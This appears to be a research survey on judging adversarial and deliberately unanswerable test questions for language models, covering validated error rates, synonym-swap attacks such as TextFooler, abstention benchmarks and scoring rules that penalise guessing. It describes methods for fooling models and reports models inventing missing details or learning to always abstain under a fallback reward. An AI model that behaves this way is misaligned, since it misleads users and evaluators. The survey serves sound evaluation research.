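Si and colleagues had professional annotators answer 50 questions from each of the four altered reading tests and 50 from the original test. Annotators could also choose "unanswerable", in which case they had to pick one of the five reasons listed earlier.

| Test set | Judged answerable | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Distracting sentences added | 98% | 89.8% |
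| Letters swapped | 100% | 94.0% |
| Wrong options taken from the passage | 98% | 95.9% |
| Wrong options written by a model | 98% | 93.9% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with excluding the questions marked unanswerable (44 out of 49, for example). If so, the annotators marked 3 of the 200 altered questions as unanswerable and answered another 13 incorrectly. Counting all 16 as defects would have given a defect rate of 8% instead of 1.5%.

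Si and colleagues examined the wrong answers and attributed them to ordinary human error, such as misreading the original text, rather than to the alterations. This may slightly understate the effect of the alterations, since the annotators made no mistakes on the 50 original questions. If the 13 mistakes had fallen at random across all the questions answered, there would be only about a 5% chance that none fell on the originals. Some alterations may have made the passages harder to read without making the questions invalid. The samples are also small, so one unanswerable question in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

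The choice of judges also matters. Crowdworkers in an earlier study scored 73.3% on the original test, so discarding every question a crowdworker missed would have removed more than a quarter of it. The professional annotators made no mistakes in 50 attempts on the same test.

Another way to allow for difficulty is to give the same people ordinary questions as well. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) had trivia enthusiasts write 1,213 questions for Quizbowl, a contest in which players hear a paragraph of increasingly easy clues and interrupt when they know the answer. The writers could see a model's guesses and which words had influenced those guesses, and they revised their clues to mislead it.

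Wallace and colleagues then read 60 of these and 60 standard championship questions, in shuffled order, to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the standard ones correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the standard ones. Without the standard questions for comparison, the error rate of about 10% on the adversarial questions might have looked like evidence that some of them were defective.

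The result makes it unlikely that a large share of the adversarial questions had no answer. It is weaker evidence about individual clues. If the opening clue fits two composers but the last clue fits only Brahms, a player can still get the question right. But a model that Wallace and colleagues score partway through the question could be marked wrong for naming the other composer. The 1,213 questions contain 6,541 sentences, and accuracy over whole questions doesn't measure how many of them are ambiguous.

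### Counting only confirmed failures

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote statements to fool a natural language inference model, which decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The paper reports the model's error rate both before and after human checking. The checked rate counts only errors that at least two annotators confirmed.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, used a similar method for questions about images. Crowdworkers wrote 75,669 questions for a leading model and reported that 33,074 of its replies (43.71%) were wrong. For each reported error, two other workers looked at the image, the question and the reply, and judged whether the reply was correct and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements.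 After this check, 28,522 errors remained, or 37.69% of all the questions.

The judges therefore rejected about one in seven of the claimed errors. In some cases they may have decided that the model was right, rather than that the question was bad, so the drop of six percentage points doesn't measure how many questions were unanswerable.

Judges also accepted some questions that some people later could not answer. Sheng and colleagues collected ten answers to each remaining question and allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. Among questions that did not ask for a number or a yes or no, this was the most common answer, and a program that always gave it scored 9.29%. The usual scoring for this task gives partial credit when only a few people give an answer, so 9.29% is not the share of bad questions.

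*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* gave the error rate after checking its current name, the validated model error rate, and claims to be the first work to compare models by it. The experiment tested whether training a reading model on generated questions made it harder for people to fool. The software randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of four models without revealing which. Each worker had to ask between five and 50 questions. An expert checked every question that fooled a model, and workers earned $0.20 per question plus a $0.50 bonus for each confirmed failure. Because the bonus depended on this check, workers had less reason to write bad questions, much as a gate removes a generator's reward for them.

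A few prolific workers could dominate the overall rate, so the main results use an average across workers. If worker i wrote qᵢ questions and eᵢ of them produced confirmed errors, then for n workers

per-worker average = (1/n) × Σ (eᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose one worker writes 50 questions and gets 2 confirmed errors, while another writes 5 and also gets 2. The overall rate is 4 out of 55, or 7.3%. The workers' individual rates are 4% and 40%, so the per-worker average is 22%.

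| Model's training data | Workers | Questions | Confirmed errors, of all questions | Per-worker average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human-written adversarial questions | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 generated questions (SynQA) | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more on other passages | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

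The fourth column is the validated error rate as this report defines it. For the last three models, the per-worker average is higher than this rate, so workers who asked fewer questions tended to succeed more often. The average describes how well a typical worker does, but it is sensitive to workers who asked very few questions. If a worker asked five, one success changes their rate by 20 points. Both measures rank the models in the same order. SynQA had about 55 confirmed errors against 71 for the model with 1.5 million extra questions, so its advantage over that model could be chance, but its lead over the two models without generated questions is too large to be chance.

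### Defective probes that the target passes

In these experiments, the judges mainly saw questions that the target had failed. That is enough to calculate the validated error rate, but defective questions that the target passed stay in the collection and distort its other uses.

The earlier generator wrote 60 valid probes, of which the target missed 8, and 40 invalid ones, of which it missed 32. If perfect judges see only the 40 probes the target missed, they will remove the 32 invalid ones, leaving a set of 68 probes, 8 of them invalid. The target's error rate on this set is 11.8%, compared with 13.3% on the valid probes alone. A second target that also misses 8 valid probes but interprets the 8 invalid ones differently from their writer would have an error rate of 23.5%, although it is just as good on valid questions.

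Judging only failures also leaves researchers without the random sample that they need to detect drift.

How many defective questions escape review depends on how often the target model gives the writer's answer to them. *Adversarial NLI* is fairly vulnerable because it has only three possible labels. A model that guesses at random on an ambiguous statement will match the writer's label a third of the time, and the statement then is not reviewed.

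In the SynQA experiment, the target model had to find a particular stretch of text in the passage, so lucky matches should be rarer. All 50 of the correctly answered questions that were checked by hand were valid, which is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 6%. If 6% of the SynQA model's roughly 765 other questions were defective, excluding them would raise its error rate only from 6.7% to about 7.1%.

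### Attacks that change existing text

Many early adversarial methods altered existing texts instead of writing new questions. They kept the original label as the reference answer, so an alteration that changed the meaning could make that answer wrong. When people judged the altered texts, they found that many of these attacks had real success rates much lower than their fooling rates.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler, a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. The attack counted as a success, although a human reader might well agree that the altered review is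 negative.

Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues thought that people might call two sentences similar just because only a few words differed, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. Changes made by a second program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

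They then used human ratings to set stricter limits on how far a replacement could move the meaning of a word or sentence, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, the average ratings rose to about 4, and the success rate fell sharply. The first three datasets in the table contain reviews, and the last two are inference tests.

| Dataset | Success with the original limits | Success with the stricter limits |
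|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The drops range from 71 to 88 percentage points, but they don't measure the share of invalid texts, because automatic limits also block some harmless changes. An average rating near 4 can also include some individual changes that alter the meaning. Still, most of TextFooler's reported success clearly depended on loose limits.

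The limits had also misled researchers about which search method was better. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but it had used looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often: 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. (The second gap could be chance, and GeneticAttack needed far more queries to the classifier.)

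*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a range of attacks to five standard language tests and had crowdworkers check the results. According to the abstract, around 90% of the examples were invalid or ambiguous, but the paper's own breakdown doesn't support such a high figure. Automatic filters removed about 60% to 80% of the examples before any person saw them. These filters mostly rejected examples that fooled one model but not two others, or that changed more than 15% of the words, and neither of these makes an example invalid.

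Of the examples shown to crowdworkers, about 30% to 40% failed because too few people agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% failed because people agreed on a label that differed from the original. If both ranges are shares of the examples shown, the crowdworkers rejected 50% to 70%. This rate is very high, but these examples had already fooled three models, and selecting examples that fool models tends to raise the share of defective ones. The rate among all the examples the attacks generated could be lower.

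Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the examples they kept, depending on the test, which they calculated by comparing one person's vote with the majority vote on the same example. Since they kept an example only if at least four of the five people agreed, this figure would be at least 80% on average, however hard the texts were. People who had not voted on which examples to keep would have given a more useful estimate.

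### Choosing judges and settling disagreements

Adding judges helps when their mistakes are independent, but a majority vote can make a shared assumption look more reliable. In the table, each judge answers the question unaided, and the rule accepts the question if enough of their answers match the reference answer. The first column assumes each judge gets a valid question right 85% of the time, the score Wang and colleagues required in training. The second is for an ambiguous question on which each judge has an even chance of choosing the writer's reading. The third is for *The Ninth Wave*, where two thirds of human answers were "orange".

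| Matches needed | Valid question accepted | Evenly ambiguous question accepted | *The Ninth Wave* accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 99.7% | 88% | 96% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 97% | 50% | 79% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 84% | 19% | 46% |

Bartolo and colleagues required at least one match out of three, which keeps nearly all valid questions but also most ambiguous ones. Wang and colleagues required four out of five, which rejects many more ambiguous questions but also about one valid question in six. For specialist questions that each judge has only a 30% chance of answering, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about 97% of valid ones.

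Experts can answer more of the hard questions, but they are scarce, and with only one expert, as in the SynQA experiment, disagreement can't be measured. Experts may also fill a gap in a question's wording without noticing, because everyone in their field would fill it the same way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified addressed some of these problems by using at least six engineers per task.

Knowing that the target failed may also affect judges, who might search harder for a defect or assume that the writer has found a real weakness. Sheng and colleagues' judges saw the model's reply, and a plausible wrong reply could have persuaded some of them that the model was right. Wallace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by shuffling adversarial and standard questions together. None of these experiments compared informed judges with uninformed ones, so the size and direction of the effect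 are unknown.

When judges disagree, researchers can ask for another vote, discard the question or have the judges explain their reasons. Another vote is quick, but it hides the disagreement, which may be the best sign of ambiguity. Discarding disputed questions removes many ambiguous ones, along with some that are valid and difficult. Asking for reasons takes longer but is more informative. If one judge says "Atlanta" and another says "Tbilisi", each can see that the other's answer also fits. If one judge has misread a date, the judges can correct the mistake and keep the question.

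### Correcting for judges' mistakes

If researchers know how often judges accept valid and invalid probes, they can estimate the true share of valid ones. Let v be that share, t the judges' true-accept rate and s their false-accept rate. The share of probes they accept is

accepted share = v t + (1 − v) s.

Solving for v gives

v = (accepted share − s) / (t − s).

For example, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts expressed positive or negative sentiment. Their answers matched the original label for 88.78% of unaltered texts and 71.86% of texts altered by nine attacks. If all the unaltered texts were labelled correctly, and people are equally accurate on altered texts that keep their meaning, then t is 88.78%.

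The value of s depends on what the invalid alterations do. If they reverse the sentiment, people will give the original label only by mistake, about 11% of the time, and the formula gives a valid share of 78%. If they leave the sentiment unclear, people might give the original label half the time, and the estimate falls to 56%. The same answers can therefore produce an estimate above or below the uncorrected 72%. An average over all nine attacks also hides large differences between them, since people matched the original label more than 80% of the time for four of the attacks.

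The same correction applies to the validated error rate if t and s describe how judges treat probes that fooled the target. Sheng and colleagues' judges accepted 86.2% of the claimed errors. If their true-accept rate was 90% and their false-accept rate 30%, the corrected error rate would be 41.0% instead of 37.69%. With rates of 95% and 50%, it would be 35.2%. (These rates are invented, but they show that judges' mistakes can push the result either way.)

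The formula requires t to be larger than s and assumes that both rates are the same for the new probes as for the ones used to measure them. That assumption can easily fail. Valid probes that fool a strong target are likely to be harder than average, so judges may wrongly reject more of them. The false-accept rate also changes if the generator starts producing subtle defects instead of obvious ones.

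Researchers can measure the two rates by mixing in questions they already know to be valid or invalid. They can use problems with proven answers as the valid questions and create invalid ones by removing an essential fact from a sound question. But a deliberate deletion may be easier to notice than an accidental ambiguity, in which case the measured false-accept rate will be too low. Sheng and colleagues mixed in questions with known answers, but they used them to identify careless workers.

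The correction also magnifies random error. In the sentiment example with unclear texts, t − s is 0.39, so a one-point error in the accepted share becomes an error of about 2.6 points in the estimate. Uncertainty about t and s adds to this, and in small samples the estimate can be above 100% or below zero. Even a good estimate gives only the overall share of valid probes, so researchers who want to remove the invalid ones still have to find them.

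### A review in which every question passed

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, report that all 1,000 questions in a random sample passed human review. Their system, SEA, searches Wikipedia for paragraphs similar to those on which the model being tested has already failed. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph, and the tested model sees only a topic, the question and the options. The eight models tested got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's.

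Five college-level students compared each reference answer with the paragraph GPT-4o had used and checked that the answer was true. This review, done with the source in view, does not test whether someone without the paragraph, like the target, could tell which answer the question calls for. Song and colleagues told GPT-4o to include enough background in each question, but the review as they describe it didn't check whether GPT-4o had done so.

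One question asks in which event a photographic series by Mimi Cherono Ng'ok "was included", and the reference answer is African Photography Encounters. The paragraph lists group exhibitions, and a series can appear in more than one of them. In the multiple-choice version, the reference answer may be the only correct option. But Song and colleagues also made the question open-ended, and the target could then name a different event that really included the series. A student comparing the reference answer with the paragraph would have no reason to object to the original question.

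The sample was well chosen, because it was large and drawn from all the generated questions, not just those the target failed. With no rejections in 1,000, the share of questions these students would reject is probably below about 0.3%. But this doesn't show how often they accept flawed questions, since Song and colleagues don't describe mixing in any with known errors. They call their result consistent with AutoBencher's, yet human raters found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions, which GPT-4 wrote, also largely from Wikipedia. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,000 questions would have errors. GPT-4o may have written better questions, or the students may have applied a more lenient test.

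In the same paper, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant source text for each of 1,000 questions it had previously answered wrongly. It then answered only 28.6% correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on its memory and ignored the text. That is possible, but some of the questions or reference answers may have been defective, or the text may not have settled the question. The new prompt also dropped the instruction to put the answer in a box, so the scoring may have missed some correct replies. People could help separate these explanations by answering a sample of these questions from the same text, without seeing the reference answers.

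## Unanswerable questions as tests of abstention

The judges described so far tried to keep unanswerable questions out of a test, but some researchers include them on purpose to test whether a model will abstain when it should.

The reference answer determines whether an unanswerable question is a fair test. Take the question of how much prednisone to give a dog of unknown weight. If the reference answer is "cannot be answered without her weight", a target that replies "50 mg" has made a genuine error. If the generator assumed a 10 kg dog and wrote "50 mg" as the reference answer, the question is defective.

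| Target's reply | Reference answer is "cannot be answered" | Reference answer is "50 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" | Marked right or wrong: wrong | Right |
| "100 mg" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "That depends on her weight" | Right | Wrong |

A deliberately unanswerable question isn't valid in the sense used so far, since it has no determinate answer, but the failures it produces are real. When a question is unanswerable by accident, a target scores worse the more reliably it abstains. A developer who notices such a question can often still use it by correcting the reference answer and regrading the replies.

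### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to refer to people or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, which the worker highlighted. Workers saw existing answerable questions for inspiration, so the new ones tended to resemble them.

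One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty and highlighted the Act as the plausible answer. Without a plausible wrong answer like this, a system could often abstain correctly just by checking whether the passage contains the right type of answer. For example, if a question asks for a year and the passage contains no years, the system can abstain without understanding the question or the passage.

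The decoys misled both systems and people. When the three systems tested gave an answer to an unanswerable question, 49% to 55% of their answers matched the highlighted decoy text exactly. Among people's false answers, 46% matched. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of the 100 supposedly unanswerable questions they inspected could be answered, so a few of these matches may have been correct.

The best system scored 66.3 on the whole test, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. According to *AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023), language models had overtaken people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by 2023, but still struggled with unanswerable questions that real users had typed into a search engine.

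### Generating unanswerable questions automatically

Early automatic methods produced easier questions than crowdworkers did. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried two methods, pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article and swapping words and names by rule. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on the questions from either method than on the human-written ones.

Tran and colleagues also paired existing questions with new paragraphs, but they kept only the difficult pairs. They trained six models and kept a pair if at least two gave an answer. This creates the reverse of the selection problem described earlier. A model is more likely to answer a question that has an answer, so this filter raises the share of pairs that are answerable by accident.

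To remove answerable pairs, they labelled 200 of the difficult pairs from each of two datasets by hand, then set a cut-off, based on the six models' confidence, that excluded every answerable pair among the 200. Three experts later reviewed 100 of the remaining questions from each dataset and put the error rates at 6% and 5%. This fresh sample gave a more realistic figure than the labelled pairs, which had been used to set the cut-off.

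Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 79% of its unanswerable questions but only 49% of those in Tran and colleagues' SQuAD set. Models trained on Tran and colleagues' set abstained on 81% of its unanswerable questions but only 30% of those in SQuAD 2.0. Tran and colleagues selected questions that had fooled six similar models, which explains some of the first gap but not the second. A high score on one kind of unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another.

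Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, used a much simpler method, replacing a word with its opposite or a name with another name from the same passage. "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" became a question about foreign mammals, or about native mammals in the United States. They compared these swaps with two trained generators, UNANSQ and CRQDA, and with the crowdworkers' questions. Three people judged 100 questions from each source. The last column of the table shows a reading model's score on SQuAD 2.0 after training with the extra questions, compared with 81.2 without them.

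| Source | Unanswerable (0 to 1) | Related to the passage (0 to 1) | Readable (1 to 3) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNANSQ | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 | 81.0 |
| CRQDA | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 82.0 |
| Swaps | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 | 82.4 (opposites), 83.6 (names) |
| Crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 | already in the training data |

CRQDA's questions were the most often unanswerable, and there were more than twice as many of them as swaps, but they helped less. Many were garbled, such as "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?" A model can learn to reject text like that without learning to compare a question with a passage. For the same reason, a test made of garbled questions would be a poor measure of whether a model notices a missing fact. UNANSQ's questions were readable and relevant, but 44% of them had answers.

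Language models can write more varied questions. In *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025), a model lists the claims in a news article. It then receives the list with a third of the claims removed and fills the gaps without the article. After repeating this several times, it discards any claim the article supports and turns the rest into questions. The articles are recent, so most of the models tested could not have learned about the events in training. The generator also writes answerable questions for comparison. Human annotators checked 216 questions of both kinds and found that the generator had labelled 94.9% correctly.

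### Looking for an answer that shouldn't exist

If a judge finds the answer to a question that was meant to be unanswerable, this shows that the question is defective, because a target that gives the correct answer will be marked wrong for not abstaining. When the tester wants answerable questions, the same result is evidence that the question is sound.

Questions wrongly labeled unanswerable distort the results more when the target is strong. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 supposedly unanswerable questions have answers, and the target gets all 70 right. The test records those 70 correct answers as failures to abstain. If the target also invents answers to 30% of the other 930 questions, a fifth of its recorded failures are correct answers. If it invents answers to only 5%, the share is 60%.

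Judges can easily miss an answer, since they have to check the whole passage to rule one out. Gautam and colleagues found several ways that swapping a word or name in a question can leave it answerable. One passage says that Grieg, Rimsky-Korsakov and Dvořák all drew on the traditional music of their homelands, so replacing Dvořák with Rimsky-Korsakov in a question about two of them doesn't change the answer. Changing "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?" also leaves the question answerable, because the passage names both parents.

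A majority vote is a poor rule for this task. If each of three judges has a 60% chance of spotting a hidden answer, a majority will spot it 65% of the time, but at least one judge will do so 94% of the time. However, if each judge has a 10% chance of falling for a decoy, rejecting a question whenever any judge offers an answer would discard 27% of the questions that really are unanswerable. It is better to have any judge who thinks there is an answer point to it, so that the others can check.

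Tran and colleagues used a similar procedure, in which experts first worked alone and gave reasons, then read one another's reasons wherever they disagreed and could change their labels. The estimated error rates fell from 10% to 6% on one dataset and from 9% to 5% on the other, so some of the answers the experts had found were probably decoys. The experts also reviewed 20 questions already known to be answerable, mixed in with the rest, and their final labels were correct for all 20. With only 20 questions, though, they could still be missing up to about 14% of hidden answers.

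Judges can also disagree because they have different standards. One passage says that a video game came out in North America in November 2006 and in Japan the following month. Most people would say that this gives the Japanese release date, December 2006. But the reading systems in these experiments could only highlight text from the passage, and "December 2006" doesn't appear in it. Whether a question about that date counts as answerable depends on what form the answer may take, so the tester has to decide which forms are allowed before the judges start.

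If the judges still disagree about a question after discussing it, reporting the score with and without that question is safer than forcing a label. For example, if they disagree on 15 of 100 questions, and a target abstains on 70 of the other 85 and 6 of the disputed ones, its abstention rate is 82% without the disputed questions and 76% if they all count as unanswerable.

Ambiguous questions need different treatment. The best reply to the Georgia question would name both capitals instead of abstaining, and the reference answer should allow for that.

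### Replies that correct the question and then answer it

If a target model is asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, it might reply that leopards have no wings, then add that a running leopard is slower than a diving falcon. This reply corrects the false premise and answers a different, sensible question. A grader that allows only "abstained" or "answered" has to choose one, although neither label fully describes the reply.

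Kirichenko and colleagues would count it as an abstention. Their definition covers caveats, partial answers and replies that point out what is wrong with the question. Other researchers use similar but not identical definitions. The instructions to the judging model in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" as a form of abstention. Those in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) are nearly identical but omit that phrase. A judge might therefore accept "Assuming she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg" as an abstention under the first set of instructions and reject it under the second.

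BullshitBench v2 is a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. According to Arena, a site that compares language models, three judging models sort each reply into clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. In petergpt's May 2026 results for *BullshitBench v2*, a chat version of GPT-5.5 gave 34 replies with clear pushback and 39 with partial recognition, so its success rate is 34% or 73%, depending on whether partial recognition counts.

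A correction may also be hard for the user to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines replies to prompts containing factual errors and finds that typically fewer than half of the replies that push back explicitly refute the error. Some agree with the user at first and correct the error later.

A grader could record separately whether the reply identifies the flaw, avoids answering the original question, and correctly answers any repaired question. The leopard reply would pass all three checks. A reply that mentions in passing that the dog's weight matters, then tells the owner to give 50 mg, would pass only the first.

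### A score that makes guessing costly

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so a target loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and scoring each reply as follows:

- 1 for a correct answer,
- 0 for "I don't know",
- −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer.

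If the target's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so guessing pays only if the target is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

A test might have 60 easy questions, 20 hard ones and 20 deliberately unanswerable ones. Two targets each get 95% of the easy questions right. One always answers, and gets 40% of the hard questions right. The other responds "I don't know" to all the hard and unanswerable questions.

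| | Always answers | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy, no credit for abstaining | 65% | 57% |
| Accuracy, credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions | 65% | 77% |
| Threshold score at t = 0.75 | −40 | 48 |

The target that invents 20 answers ranks higher on ordinary accuracy. It ranks lower when abstaining on the unanswerable questions earns credit, and also on the threshold score. The target that always answers scores 40 points lower than one that says "I don't know" to everything.

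The rule also limits the damage from questions that are unanswerable by accident. If the prednisone question has "50 mg" as its reference answer, a target that abstains gets 0 instead of being counted as wrong. But abstaining scores 0 on both hard and impossible questions, so the score can't show whether the target recognised the difference.

One way to extend the scoring rule is to treat "this cannot be answered" as an answer, worth 1 point if true and −3 if false, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The cautious target would score 68 if it made this claim about exactly the 20 unanswerable questions. If it made the claim about all 40 questions it was unsure of, it would gain 20 points and lose 60, for a total of 8, which is worse than the 48 in the table for saying "I don't know" to all 40. This extension works only if the tester has found nearly all the hidden answers, because otherwise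 a target could lose 3 points for a correct reply.

Kalai and colleagues exclude questions whose intended meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as the Georgia question. On these questions, a target can be highly confident in its reading and still lose points.

In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in each of 4,326 factual questions (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This improved the score at every penalty when the question stated the scoring rule, but lowered accuracy when it didn't. These questions have answers, so the results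 show overconfidence about facts, not a failure to spot defective questions.

### How well models abstain now

AbstentionBench provides the broadest evidence, though on older models. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. On average, larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

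Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, even in mathematics and science. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they then invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

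The judging model in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudged abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that abstained on 20% of questions would appear to abstain on 27%, and one that abstained on 90% would appear to abstain on 80%. The real differences between models could therefore be larger than the reported ones.

More recent models can do much better, at least on nonsense. Arena reports rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91% on BullshitBench v2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. OpenAI's models rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Longer reasoning still didn't reliably help, and it hurt several model families. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time. Every question in the set is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

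Comparing abstention on matched questions, with and without the correct option, shows how much of it is a response to the missing answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on both versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. A model that abstained on 65% of the altered questions and 60% of the originals would barely be responding to the missing answer, although the first figure alone might make it look cautious. The questions are specialised, though, and a model that can't identify the correct answer can't easily detect its removal.

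*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) matches unanswerable questions to answerable ones more closely, by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle. If a model solves the original and abstains on the altered version, it is unlikely to have abstained because it didn't know the subject.

Recognising that one doesn't know an answer and recognising a bad question seem to be separate abilities. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that a model's uncertainty about its answer doesn't adequately identify unanswerable questions, which need a different signal. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise distinguishes flaws in a question from the limits of a particular model. A target model that abstains whenever it is unsure can still confidently answer a question that has a false premise.

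Training can improve abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, and reports that the model matches or beats much larger models without this training.

But a good scoring rule doesn't always work as a training reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gives a model 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, which creates the same incentives as Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = c. In a maze experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning soon produced a model that always took the fallback whenever c was 0.3 or higher. Once a model almost always abstains, it has few successes to learn from. The proposed remedy is to maximise

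(1 − c) log(p_success) + c log(1 − p_error),

which falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model still has an incentive to attempt the task.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The figures imply that the model was right on at most two thirds of the problems it attempted, although a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80%. Because these problems have answers, the result shows that a model can learn to abstain when it is likely to fail, but not that it can recognise a defective question.

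## How the metric decides which generator looks best

Which question generator ranks first can depend on what the researcher chooses to count. In the invented example below, three generators each write 1,000 probes for the same target, and the researcher knows which probes are valid.

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid probes (number that fool the target) | 400 (120) | 800 (160) | 980 (98) |
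| Invalid probes (number that fool the target) | 600 (570) | 200 (180) | 20 (18) |
| Fooling rate | 69.0% | 34.0% | 11.6% |
| Failure rate among valid probes | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Valid failures per probe written | 12.0% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| Valid share of failures | 17% | 47% | 84% |

A comes first on the fooling rate and on the failure rate among valid probes. B comes first on valid failures per probe written, which is the validated error rate when the judges make no mistakes. C comes first on the valid share of failures.

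The fooling rate is the easiest of the four to measure because it needs no judges. It puts an upper limit on the validated error rate and shows how many failures would need checking, but it can't show which generator is better. For a developer who wants to find and repair weaknesses, valid failures per probe written is more useful. By that measure B does better, exposing 160 genuine errors in 1,000 attempts compared with 120 for A.

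The failure rate among valid probes suits someone who is building a hard test and plans to check every probe. A's 400 valid probes would make the hardest test of the three, although most of A's probes are invalid. The valid share of failures matters most to someone who will act on failures without checking them, such as by training the target on the reference answers. Five out of six training examples from A would then be defective.

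The choice of generator can also depend on cost. If writing a probe costs w and checking a failure costs r, the average cost per confirmed error is 8.3w + 5.8r with A, 6.3w + 2.1r with B and 10.2w + 1.2r with C. A is always more expensive than B. C is cheapest when checking a failure costs more than about 4.2 times as much as writing a probe, which is likely if a language model writes the probes and experts check the failures.

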